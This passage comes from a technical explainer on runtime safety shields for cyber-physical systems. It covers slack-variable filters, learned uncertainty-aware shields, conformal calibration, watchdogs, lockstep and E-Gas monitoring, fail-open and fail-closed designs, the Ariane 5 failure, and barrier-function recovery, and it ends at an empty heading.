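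A common response is to add slack variables, which let the solver violate a constraint but add a penalty for doing so. If the penalty is the same for both rules, the car brakes at about 3.25 and violates both slightly. If the designer makes the penalty for the wall rule nine times as large, the car brakes at 3.45. The solver always finds an answer, but the safety proof does not cover any step in which the filter uses slack.

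Slack can weaken a filter even when its constraints can be satisfied. Suppose the only rule is to brake at 3 or harder, while the untrusted controller commands a constant speed. The solver minimises the squared change to the command plus a penalty *p* times the squared slack, so it trades safety against interference. With *p* = 1, the car brakes at only 1.5, and with *p* = 100, it brakes at 2.97.

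Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, show that slack variables can hide the lack of an acceptable plan. In their simulation, a drone flies across a road towards a goal, and its camera-based position estimate can fail at any time. If it fails, the drone must land off the road using only its orientation and velocity sensors. One controller looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, and by then no acceptable plan existed. The slack variables allowed the program to return a plan anyway, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

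Their own controller, like Park and colleagues' filter, keeps a stored backup plan, which the drone follows if the camera fails. The plan must start with the same command as the normal one and end in a recovery set, here "landed, and clear of the road". In the simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. (A perfect monitor told it when the camera had failed.)

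The recovery set also prevents infeasibility, because one step later the planner can still follow the rest of its last plan and add a command that keeps the plant in the set. For the car with the lorry behind it, the final state would be "stationary and clear of the wall". Braking from 20 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared takes 67 metres, so a planner that respects both rules starts to brake 67 metres from the wall and never reaches the conflict at 46 metres.

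That argument holds only if the disturbance stays within its bound. A larger one can push the plant out of the tube, and then neither the stored plan nor the final set is guaranteed to work. The stored plan is probably still the best of the three responses because it was safe under similar conditions, whereas slack produces a command that isn't backed by any plan.

Groups of robots have a further source of infeasibility, because each must choose a command without knowing what the others will do. Lederer and colleagues' filter first looks for a command that is safe whatever the others choose. If there is none, the robot has to stay close to a safe policy that the group learned in advance. The permitted deviation is

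Δ / (*M* *L*),

where Δ is the group's spare margin, *M* is the number of robots and *L* measures how strongly a command can affect the margin. The rule always has a solution, because the safe policy itself satisfies it. But the robots share the margin equally, so if each of four robots may deviate by 0.25, each of 20 may deviate by only 0.05.

### When the environment breaks a rule

Discrete shields usually have no equivalent of "slightly outside the set". If the tank's environment draws two units when the model allows one, the result depends on the tank's state. In two of the six recoverable states, level 1 with the valve open and level 2 with it closed, the tank runs dry at once. In two others, it survives whatever the controller does. In the remaining two, it survives only if the controller chose "open", and the ordinary shield left that choice to the controller.

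A shield can also fail because of how its specification is written. Designers often write the specification as an implication: if the environment obeys its rules, then the plant stays safe. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so once the environment has permanently broken a rule, any behaviour satisfies the specification, including overflowing the tank. Nothing in the specification then makes a synthesis program choose a shield that still protects the plant over one that doesn't.

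An adaptive shield monitors the assumptions as well as the plant. When it observes a violation, it replaces the broken assumption with a weaker one consistent with what has happened, solves the game again and installs the new shield. After a surge, the tank's designer might want a shield that tolerates one more surge. The game for that shield, as above, has four winning states.

However, the tank may not be in any of them. A surge from level 3 with the valve open leaves the tank at level 2 with the valve closed, which is recoverable under the old rule but not under the new one. The new shield can only open the valve. If demand is low in the next step, the tank reaches level 2 with the valve open, and the new guarantee holds from there. Adaptation therefore protects the plant from later violations only if the plant survives the first with enough margin.

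Sometimes the weaker assumption leaves no winning states, as with unlimited surges. Specification repair then weakens the guarantee too. For the tank, the designer might give up "never run dry" to keep "never overflow", because running dry ruins a pump but an overflow floods a building. "Never overflow" is easy to enforce on its own, because extra outflow never causes an overflow. Ranking the rules is an engineering decision better made in advance, since a program that searches for any winnable specification may discard the most important rule.

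Probabilistic monitors can allow for errors in their models by using ranges of probabilities instead of single values. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) returns to the aircraft approaching a runway with ground traffic. Its monitor learns an interval for the probability of each state change from simulated runs, then reports the highest risk under any model within those intervals. If the true probability that a vehicle enters the runway in the next step is 0.10 and the learned interval is 0.05 to 0.15, the monitor uses 0.15 and overestimates the risk.

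Skurka and colleagues prove that such a monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations, provided the true model lies inside the intervals. If urgent repairs raise the probability to 0.30, the true model falls outside them, and the guarantee no longer applies. More data from ordinary days would only narrow the interval around the old value. The method also takes the list of possible transitions as given, for example from the laws of motion, so an event missing from the list has no interval.

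### A learned shield that checks its own predictions

Some tasks have no usable equations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies one such task, in which a robot arm pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. The shield learns a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the "latent" state) and predicts how a command will change them. It then solves an approximate safety game inside that model to obtain a monitor and a backup.

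A learned model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations missing from its training data. In one example, the training data contained no cases of a simulated car entering a forbidden region. When researchers used the model to predict a drive into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. A shield trained on these predictions would classify the region as harmless.

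Seo and colleagues detect this by training several small predictors on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. The measure is

*D* = (spread of the combined prediction) − (average spread of the individual predictions),

with spread measured by a form of entropy. If every predictor gives the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms cancel and *D* is zero: the outcome is noisy, but the model knows how noisy. If each predictor is confident and they contradict one another, *D* is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover the case. The safety game treats any transition with *D* above a threshold as a failure, so the backup learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

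The same measure tells the shield when it has become unreliable. At each step, the filter applies three rules:

1. If the command leads to a state that the monitor judges safe, pass it.
2. If not, and the predictors agree about the backup's command, use the backup.
3. If they disagree about the backup's command too, halt and ask for a human.

When the researchers changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga task, the disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter continued to correct an operator's unsafe push. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the backup's command, and the robot halted. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't establish how often the filter would miss a necessary halt or halt unnecessarily.

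The evidence for the filter as a whole is better. In simulations from 1,000 random starting positions, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Commands overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
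| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last row uses a cruder measure that doesn't separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from ordinary noise. It prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On the real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the disagreement check and in 82% with a filter that accounted only for known failures.

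These are large improvements, but the shield still fails in one simulated attempt out of five, so it is not a safety guarantee, and Seo and colleagues don't claim it is. They point out that the predictors can agree on a wrong prediction, even on familiar data. The check also uses the same compressed images as the shield, so an error in them can make both wrong. Halting, like the latching brake, helps only where stopping is safe.

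### What calibration promises after conditions change

The halt rule is sensitive to its threshold. In a simulated driving task, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by the same amount had a smaller effect, reducing the share of safe states the monitor recognised from 93% to 85%.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which turns recorded scores into a probability guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. If 30 recorded runs and one new run all come from the same conditions, the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the 28th smallest of the 30 recorded scores, the new run's score therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below it.

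These numbers are from the Jenga task, where a run's score was the level of disagreement that 90% of its transitions stayed below. The threshold is guaranteed to cover at least 90% of the transitions in at least 90% of new runs from familiar conditions. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, which depend on the share of unfamiliar transitions that exceed the threshold. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of recordings. With 30 runs, there is about a 4% chance of drawing a set whose threshold covers fewer than 80% of new runs.

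Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit missed faults instead, which requires recordings of faults. They first choose how large an error in the estimated position the controller should tolerate. A generous limit makes the controller more cautious all the time, and a tight one triggers the backup more often. They then calibrate the alarm on the moments when recorded runs first exceeded the limit. The probability of missing such a fault is at most

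δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV.

Here δ is the chosen risk, *n* is the number of recorded faults, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far conditions at the time of a fault have shifted since calibration, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With δ at 5% and 19 recorded faults, the limit is 10% without a shift and 40% with a shift of 0.3. The monitor may still work well, but the guarantee no longer establishes that, and nobody can put a tight bound on the shift without further assumptions.

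The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Its vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In a demonstration of 20 runs without a backup, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway every time. The researchers then calibrated the alarm on 100 recorded runs in mixed weather and tested it on 900 more, with braking to a stop as the backup. With the miss limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the alarm triggered the backup, the aircraft would have failed without it.

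The rain was new to the vision network, but the alarm's 100 calibration runs included bad weather. Conformal calibration can therefore protect a plant from a shift that the designers expected and sampled. If the 900 test runs had included a kind of weather missing from the calibration runs, the last term in the formula would have applied.

### Alarms that are too frequent and too late

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a monitor's false-alarm rate can drift from its target. It studied two learned robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, on simulated table-top tasks. One monitor read the controller's internal activity. The researchers used validation data to set its threshold so that it would raise a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. On tasks held out from training, it did so in 26.5%, averaged over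 three training runs. A simpler monitor, which counted the steps since the arm had last moved noticeably, had the same target and raised false alarms in about 7%, but it was tested on tasks it had already seen.

To find out whether an alarm came in time, the team saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps. They restarted each failed episode several times from each saved point, for a total of 128,340 restarts. Each time, they either let the controller continue or first ran a short scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, sometimes released its grip, and then pulled back. They called a point recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%.

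When execution continued, every real monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable point in more than half of the episodes where this could be measured. But an alarm at a random time was also late in about 73% of recoverable failures with one of the two controllers. For that controller on the main set of tasks, only 14 of 66 failures had a recoverable point, and the last one typically came early, at step 44 of 220.

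With the scripted recovery as an option, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable point. As with the gentle brakes, whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. But the script did worse in a test with heavy added noise, where 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if the controller continued and only 41 if the script ran first.

False alarms did more harm than late ones. If an alarm stops the robot and resets the task, catching a failure with the step-counting monitor saved about 87 steps of wasted motion, which the researchers counted as 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm did harm equal to 1.24 resets, because the robot lost a good attempt and had to start again. Only 14% of episodes failed, so there were about six successes for every failure. The monitor would have had a net benefit only with a false-alarm rate below 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure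 at the first step would have needed a rate below about 3%.

This calculation depends on failures doing little harm. All 262 failures in the experiments were episodes that ran out of time, with nothing broken and nobody hurt, and the researchers assumed the costs. If a missed failure could injure someone, a shield with many more false alarms could be worth having. The response to an alarm also matters. When the same alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although on the main tasks no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

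## What happens when the shield stops running?

A shield can stop running like any other program. Good readings and an accurate model don't help while its processor is down. The damage depends on whether something detects the failure and can still act in time.

Suppose the car's shield runs on its own computer. It checks the learned controller's commands ten times a second and sends the approved ones to the motor and brakes over a cable. The shield can stop working in at least six ways.

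| Failure | What happens | Where it surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The shield sends no more commands | At any device that expects a regular signal from it |
| Missed deadline | A correct command arrives late | At a timer with a tight enough limit |
| Frozen output | The last command repeats for ever | Only where a device checks a counter or time stamp that should change with each command |
| Exhausted memory or processor time | Checks slow down, then stop | First as missed deadlines, later as a crash |
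| Lost power | Everything on the same supply stops at once | At devices with their own supply, or at a spring that the power was holding back |
| Lost link to the actuator | The shield runs normally, but its commands don't arrive | At the far end of the cable, or at the shield if the actuator acknowledges each command |

Many small computers drive a motor through a timer circuit that repeats its last setting without help from the program, so if the program crashes, the output can stay frozen at that setting and the motor keeps running. The lecture slides *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems* (NC State University, 2025) also list the opposite case, in which a software bug overwrites the timer's setting.

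Missed deadlines are easy to overlook in test results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety for robots with learned controllers, warns that a numerically correct command can be unsafe if it arrives too late, and that average delays can't rule this out. If a shield usually takes 20 milliseconds per check but takes 400 milliseconds once an hour, its average is still about 20 milliseconds.

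A broken connection between the shield and the brake can go unnoticed for months. Suppose a wire runs from the shield to the emergency brake and carries current only when the shield signals for braking. If the wire breaks in March, the fault has no effect until June, when the shield signals for braking and the brake doesn't engage. If the wire instead carries current all the time and the brake engages when the current stops, the car brakes as soon as the wire breaks.

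### Separating the shield from the controller

Brat and Pai require that a monitor "shall not be impacted, rendered inoperable, or unavailable" by conditions that also make the controller fail, and they require the same of the backup. These conditions include heat, a power dip, an unexpected input and a fault in a shared operating system, as well as bugs in the controller. They ask for independence in general only "to the extent possible", since a shield in a car inevitably depends on the car.

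The cheapest kind of separation is a partition on a shared computer. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* describes running monitors this way under operating systems that follow ARINC 653, an avionics standard. Each program has its own region of memory and its own slots in a fixed schedule. In a hypothetical schedule, the controller gets 70 milliseconds of every 100 and the monitor gets 20. If the controller gets stuck in a loop, the operating system interrupts it after 70 milliseconds and the monitor runs as usual. If the controller leaks memory, it can use up only its own region.

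A monitor can also run out of resources by itself. Goodloe's group generates its monitors with Copilot, a tool that guarantees each one needs a constant amount of time and memory, so a monitor cannot slow down as its records pile up.

Partitions still share a processor, an operating system and a power supply. NC State's slides give the example of a voltage regulator that should supply 3.3 volts but fails and passes on 5. That could destroy the chip and every partition on it.

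In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the trusted part of Simplex, the decision logic and the backup controller, onto dedicated hardware. On a shared computer, an error in the operating system or the processor could disable both. The complex controller still runs on an ordinary processor and operating system, and if that processor crashes, the dedicated hardware can still switch to the backup.

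The team injected faults into a system that balanced an inverted pendulum, and it withstood faults in the controller software and the operating system. They also applied the design to a cardiac pacemaker, which a patient's heart may depend on. In a related industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking to help design the decision logic and then generated the circuit description from it. This is practical because the decision logic is small.

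Physical separation is never complete, because the shield has to receive the controller's commands. Goodloe uses the term "fault-containment region" for a part of a system that faults cannot spread out of, but warns that faults may still travel over the channels between regions. For example, a broken controller could send thousands of messages a second and leave the shield no time to check any of them, unless the receiving hardware limits the rate.

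### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a response, often a reset, when the heartbeat fails. CentOS's *About external watchdogs* describes three kinds of watchdog.

A timeout watchdog only checks that each heartbeat arrives before a deadline. If the car's shield runs every 100 milliseconds, the deadline might be 120 milliseconds after the last heartbeat. This catches a crash, but it misses a shield stuck in a short loop that includes the heartbeat instruction. That shield would send a heartbeat every few milliseconds without checking any commands.

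A windowed watchdog also rejects heartbeats that come too early. If it accepts them only between 80 and 120 milliseconds after the last one, it detects the stuck loop at the first early heartbeat. A question-and-answer watchdog also requires correct replies to its queries. If the queries change, a program stuck on one output can't keep answering correctly.

The part of the program that sends the heartbeat also matters, because a separate timer routine can keep sending it on schedule after the main program has stopped. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager*, a standard for car software, includes checks that a program's steps run in the right order and meet their deadlines. In the car's shield, the checkpoints might be "reading received", "prediction finished", "decision made" and "command sent". The program would send the heartbeat only after passing all four in the right order and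 on time.

The watchdog has to be fast enough for the plant. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second when the shield crashes, and the untrusted controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. The car would hit the wall after about 2.15 seconds, but the brakes must engage within about 300 milliseconds for it to stop in time. If the watchdog takes up to 120 milliseconds to detect that the shield has crashed and the brakes take 100 milliseconds to respond, the total is at most 220 milliseconds and the car stops. With a watchdog limit of 250 milliseconds, the total could reach 350 milliseconds, and the car would hit the wall.

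Very tight limits also cause unnecessary stops. A limit of 105 milliseconds would stop the car whenever the shield was 6 milliseconds late, even on an empty road.

### Lockstep processors

A watchdog mostly checks that the shield is running on time, so it can miss a shield that computes the wrong answer on schedule. In a lockstep design, two processors run the same program on the same inputs, and a comparator circuit checks that their outputs match. If radiation flips a bit inside one processor, the outputs soon differ and the comparator detects the mismatch. Designers often run one processor a few clock cycles behind the other so that a voltage spike doesn't hit both at the same step of the program.

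With only two processors, the comparator can't identify which one is wrong. It can stop both or return both to an earlier state. In *New Techniques for Improving the Performance of the Lockstep Architecture*, Abate, Sterpone and colleagues (2009) combined lockstep with saved checkpoints to handle radiation-induced errors in equipment for space and other critical missions.

Lockstep covers only what the designer has duplicated. In the earlier example, a memory error changed the shield's braking figure from 5 to 10. Two processors that read the same damaged memory would both use 10, and the comparator would find no difference. A software bug also goes undetected, because both processors run the same program.

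### Three levels in an engine controller

The E-Gas concept combines several of these defences in an ordinary product. "E-Gas" refers to the electronic accelerator pedal. In older cars a cable connected the pedal to the throttle, but in newer ones a computer reads the pedal and moves the throttle with a motor, so a computer fault could make the car accelerate by itself. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), a post on an engineer's blog, the German carmakers Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler compared their monitoring systems for petrol and diesel engines, found them almost the same, and agreed on a standard.

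Level 1 does the normal work. It reads the pedal and other sensors and calculates how much torque the engine should produce.

Level 2 checks Level 1. In a simplified example, the driver presses the pedal a tenth of the way down. Level 2 uses its own simpler calculation to determine that the engine should produce no more than 40 newton metres of torque. If the engine is producing 150, something in Level 1 has gone wrong, and Level 2 orders a reduction. A second post in the *E-gas Monitoring Concept* series explains that engineers should develop the two levels independently, so that a systematic error does not affect both in the same way.

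However, Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same processor, so a fault there could corrupt both the calculation and the check. NC State's slides give the example of a processor whose multiply instruction fails. Level 1 might then calculate the wrong torque, and Level 2 might calculate a limit that is wrong by the same factor.

Level 3 checks the processor. It includes a separate module with its own clock, which sends the main processor changing questions. To answer, the processor must run test calculations with the kinds of instructions Level 2 uses and combine the results with marks the Level 2 routines leave as they run. The module checks whether each reply is correct and when it arrives. A broken multiply instruction gives a wrong number, a skipped Level 2 routine leaves out its mark, and a crashed processor doesn't reply at all.

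The module counts errors instead of acting on the first one, because a single wrong answer may come from a brief electrical disturbance. Suppose it sends a question every 40 milliseconds and acts on the third wrong answer. If a permanent fault begins just after a correct answer, the module cuts power to the throttle motor about 120 milliseconds later. A spring then returns the throttle to a nearly closed position, and the car loses most of its engine power.

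The module can cut the power without relying on the main processor, but the switch it uses could be stuck, which would be a latent fault. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, another engineer's blog post, explains that the control unit tests these shutoff paths in every driving cycle. The next test should therefore detect a switch that sticks during a trip.

The questions can't show that Level 2's torque limit is sensible. If an engineer typed in 400 newton metres instead of 40, the processor would run the wrong check without error and answer every question correctly. Lockstep has the same limitation, and the remedy for both is to verify the design before the car goes on sale.

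Other products have adopted the three levels, including a prototyping computer from dSPACE, which makes equipment for developing vehicle electronics. Texas Instruments, the chip maker, says the architecture can be used for applications other than engines if diagnosing faults is feasible and the architecture meets the new application's timing and robustness needs. The final response must also suit the application. A driver can usually coast to the roadside after losing engine power, but cannot steer there if the car has lost power to an electric steering system with no mechanical connection.

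### Who watches the watcher?

In E-Gas, Level 2 monitors Level 1, Level 3 monitors the processor that runs both, and a test checks Level 3's shutoff switch. Each of these can fail, and so could a fourth level. Real designs end the chain in a few ways, each with its own assumptions.

Many designs end with a device simple enough for engineers to examine completely. A watchdog, for example, needs little more than a clock, a counter and a switch, and it has no operating system to crash. Relying on a watchdog assumes that it is separate from the shield. If they share a clock and that clock stops, the watchdog's counter stops too and never reaches its limit. Relying on it also assumes that somebody tests it, since simple hardware can wear out or stick.

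A design can also fall back on a passive physical default. In a spring-applied brake, electric power holds the brake off, so the spring applies it when the power fails, and nothing has to detect the failure. NI (2012), a maker of industrial control equipment, published an intermediate design in which a programmable circuit stores a safe setting for every output and monitors the main controller with a watchdog. NI offered this as untested example code, and the circuit still needs power to hold its settings.

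The spring works only if its resting position is safe, it has not broken or rusted in place, and the failure really does remove the power. The last condition may not hold. NC State's slides distinguish a regulator that fails at 0 volts, which lets the spring apply the brake, from one that fails at 5 volts, which keeps the brake off.

The last way is to have two devices check each other. The E-Gas module sends test questions to the main processor, and the processor can test the module by occasionally giving a deliberately wrong answer and confirming that the error count rises. If it doesn't, the processor can shut down the throttle itself. This works unless both devices fail, together or one after the other, before the next check. It also assumes that a mistaken shutdown does little harm, because a faulty device may trigger one when the other is healthy.

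When a mistaken shutdown would be dangerous, designers can use three or more units and let the majority decide. But voting is vulnerable to Byzantine faults, in which units receive different versions of the same message. If a weak sensor sends a voltage halfway between "0" and "1", for example, one healthy unit may read it as 0 and another as 1. Goodloe describes monitors that handled this by exchanging the values they had received before voting. With redundant sensors, they could tolerate one such fault, and the team tested them with injected faults and in flight. He also notes that replicated hardware needs complex software to manage it, so this approach gives up some of the simplicity that made the shield trustworthy.

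### Fail-closed and fail-open

Once something has detected that the shield is down, the actuators still need a command. A fail-open design keeps taking commands from the untrusted controller, while a fail-closed design puts the actuators in a fixed position.

The fixed position is a crude backup controller that sends the same command whatever happens. Like any other backup, it has a recoverable set, and failing closed is safe only if the plant is in that set when the shield fails.

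A factory press has many states from which a fixed action will keep it safe without the shield. If the shield that detects the operator's hands fails, the machine disengages its drive and applies a brake. Production stops, but nobody is hurt, and the press stays safe for as long as it has no power. A parked robot is simpler still, since it only has to stay where it is. An aircraft in flight has almost no such states, because no single fixed position of its engines and control surfaces will fly it safely to a runway and land it.

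*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop may suit a stationary robot arm but not a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. It recommends responses that depend on the task, such as backing away, putting the load down or moving to a stable support. These responses need working sensors, controls and power, so the survey advises keeping enough energy in reserve for them. It also advises running balance and braking control on the robot itself, so that losing the network connection doesn't disable them.

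A rough calculation can help designers choose between failing open and failing closed. Suppose a driverless car's untrusted controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the shield fails six minutes before the next motorway exit. If the car fails open and drives on to the exit, the chance of a dangerous mistake is about one in 10,000. If it fails closed and stops in its lane, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, then stopping is ten times as risky. The two risks would be about equal if the car had to drive for an hour before it could pull over.

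This calculation is weak because it takes the controller's error rate from times when everything was working. If overheating crashed the shield, it may also be affecting the controller, and the true risk of driving on could be far higher. Failing open is easier to justify when a competent controller was already in charge and the shield was only an added safeguard. For example, if an automatic ground-avoidance system shuts itself off and tells the pilot, the pilot can still fly the aircraft.

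A plant that cannot stop, and whose controller should not be trusted alone, needs a "fail-operational" design, in which the function continues after a failure. That usually means a second unit ready to take over, as in the system-level Simplex design. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for internal faults in self-driving vehicles are reactive, meaning that they respond after the vehicle has detected or reliably inferred the fault. Such a method depends on the fault being noticed and on the second unit working when that happens.

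### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The equipment that failed was part of the rocket's guidance, not a shield, but it had the kind of standby unit that a fail-operational shield relies on.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes two inertial reference systems that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a "hot" standby. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it was supposed to switch to the standby immediately.

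The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to.

The cause was a number too large for its format. Both units were still running a routine that aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the value never came near the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. Both units measured the same flight with the same program, so both conversions failed at almost the same time.

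Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was wrong for the horizontal value, so its unprotected conversion could crash the computer.

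The error led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required a unit to report any such error, save a record of it and shut down its processor. Shutting down is sensible after a random hardware fault, because the standby is unlikely to fail at the same moment, but a design error is present in both units from the start. Lions and his colleagues traced the rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures, and pointed out that the rule had switched off two healthy units. Restarting them in flight was not feasible, because a unit could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation after a shutdown.

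The active unit did report its failure, but it sent the diagnostic data on the line that normally carried flight data, and the main computer treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

This standby would not have met Brat and Pai's requirement, written decades later for aircraft shields, because the condition that stopped one unit also stopped the other. Both units ran the same software, so separate hardware did not protect against an error in it. Keeping a unit running would have required different software in the standby, or a program that could continue its other functions after a conversion failed.

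The board recommended confining such errors to the task in which they occur, where feasible. On Flight 501, the alignment routine would then have stopped, but the units could have kept measuring the rocket's orientation. The board also recommended never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data. But on Qantas Flight 72, a faulty unit kept sending data, labelled false values as valid, and set off two sudden dives. Best-effort data is safest when it is accurately labelled to show how far the receiver can rely on it.

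Engineers could have exposed the fault before launch by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody ran this test, because the unit's specification didn't include the new rocket's trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight control system used software models in place of both units. The models didn't contain the faulty conversion, so the simulated rocket flew normally.

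One protective system on the rocket did work. When the boosters tore away from the main stage, the links between them broke and triggered the self-destruct charges. The debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna near the launch pad. Searchers recovered both inertial units there and read the cause of the failure from the units' memory.

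## How can a shield recover after a failure?

After an outage, a shield may have to recover from three problems. The plant may have left the safe set, the shield's program may have stopped, and the shield may have lost its record of earlier events that its rules depend on. Fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, a restarted shield can run without errors and still permit a forbidden action because it has lost the record that someone cancelled an approval.

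### Bringing the plant back to the safe set

Forward invariance means a plant that starts inside the safe set stays inside it. Some barrier functions also make the set attractive, so a plant outside it moves back towards it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows that this attraction depends on where the barrier condition holds.

Outside the safe set, where the margin *h* is negative, the condition makes *h* rise at a rate of at least −α*h*. If the condition holds throughout an open region around the set, the shortfall −*h* serves as a Lyapunov function, which is zero in the set and positive and falling outside it. A plant that starts close enough to the set must then approach it. According to *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025), if the condition holds in every possible state, the plant approaches the set from any starting state.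 *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) imposes the condition only inside the safe set, so its theorem guarantees only that a plant inside will stay there.

Suppose somebody pushes the warehouse cart 40 centimetres past its painted line. With α = 1, the filter makes the cart back up at 0.4 metres per second at first, then slow down as it nears the line. The cart is about 15 centimetres past the line after one second and 2 centimetres past it after three. In theory it never quite reaches the line. If the designer instead sets the filter's line 10 centimetres further from the shelf than the painted one, the cart crosses back over the painted line after 1.6 seconds.

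The cart's motor limits how far past the filter's line this works. If the cart can reverse at no more than 0.5 metres per second, it can't satisfy the condition with α = 1 when it is more than 50 centimetres past the line. With α = 0.25 it can satisfy the condition up to 2 metres past, but it returns more slowly.

The plant still converges to the set under small disturbances that fade to zero as it gets closer. A small steady disturbance leaves the plant near a slightly larger set, as the slope did with the cart. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) reaches the same two conclusions for barrier functions suited to plants whose commands affect the margin only indirectly, for example by changing a speed that later changes a position.

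No region of attraction includes states where irreversible harm has occurred. If the cart has knocked over the shelf, the filter will still back the cart up to the line and *h* will return to zero, but the shelf will stay broken. If the state included the shelf's condition, no command would lead from "broken" back to the safe set. The braking car also cannot recover once its margin is negative. Attraction is useful for limits that leave some room before real damage, such as a painted line or a temperature limit set well below the point where goods spoil.

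### Planning a way back from further out

Filters that plan ahead have a different problem outside the recoverable set, because no plan there satisfies all the constraints. Slack variables allow constraint violations so that the filter can always find a plan, but they don't guarantee that the system will return to the set. The filter may find a plan with a small total violation, follow its first step, and then find another plan with the same total.

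*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) reduces the total violation by tightening the constraints along the plan. In a made-up example with the cart, a state one step ahead must be 1 centimetre inside the line, a state two steps ahead 2 centimetres inside, and so on. If the plan puts the cart 20 centimetres past the line in two steps' time, the filter counts a violation of 22 centimetres. One step later, the same state is only one step ahead, so the violation is 21 centimetres. Continuing the old plan therefore reduces the violation, and a new plan has to do at least as well.

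That leaves the end of the plan, which may not reach the terminal set, the small region where the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Wabersich and Zeilinger measure the final state's distance from that region with an ordinary control barrier function, which guarantees that some further command will reduce it. With ξ₀ to ξ_*N*₋₁ for the violations along the plan, ξ_*N* for the shortfall at its end and *w* for a large weight, the filter computes

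*h*_PB(*x*) = the smallest possible value of *w*ξ_*N* + ξ₀ + ξ₁ + … + ξ_*N*₋₁.

If a state has several constraints, each ξ before the last stands for the combined size of their violations. The value *h*_PB is zero when a fully acceptable plan exists and positive otherwise. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for a large enough *w*, *h*_PB is a barrier function, with the sign reversed so that zero means safe. The plant recovers from any state where *h*_PB is at most *w*γ, where γ is a level of the terminal barrier function below which the final state can still be brought into the terminal set. This region is at least as large as the one around the terminal set alone, and a larger *w* allows the filter to recover from larger violations, up to the numerical limits of the solver.

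The filter never relaxes the actuator limits. After calculating the smallest violation, it looks for the command closest to the untrusted controller's that does not increase that violation, so the controller keeps some influence during the recovery. The first calculation needs only the plant's state and can run while the controller is still computing its command. A drawback of the tightening is that the plant returns to a somewhat smaller set than the one where the original filter works. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method in simulations of a simple linear system and a vehicle. Their proof assumes that the model is accurate during the recovery, so a second unexpected disturbance can interrupt the recovery.

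### Restarting the shield

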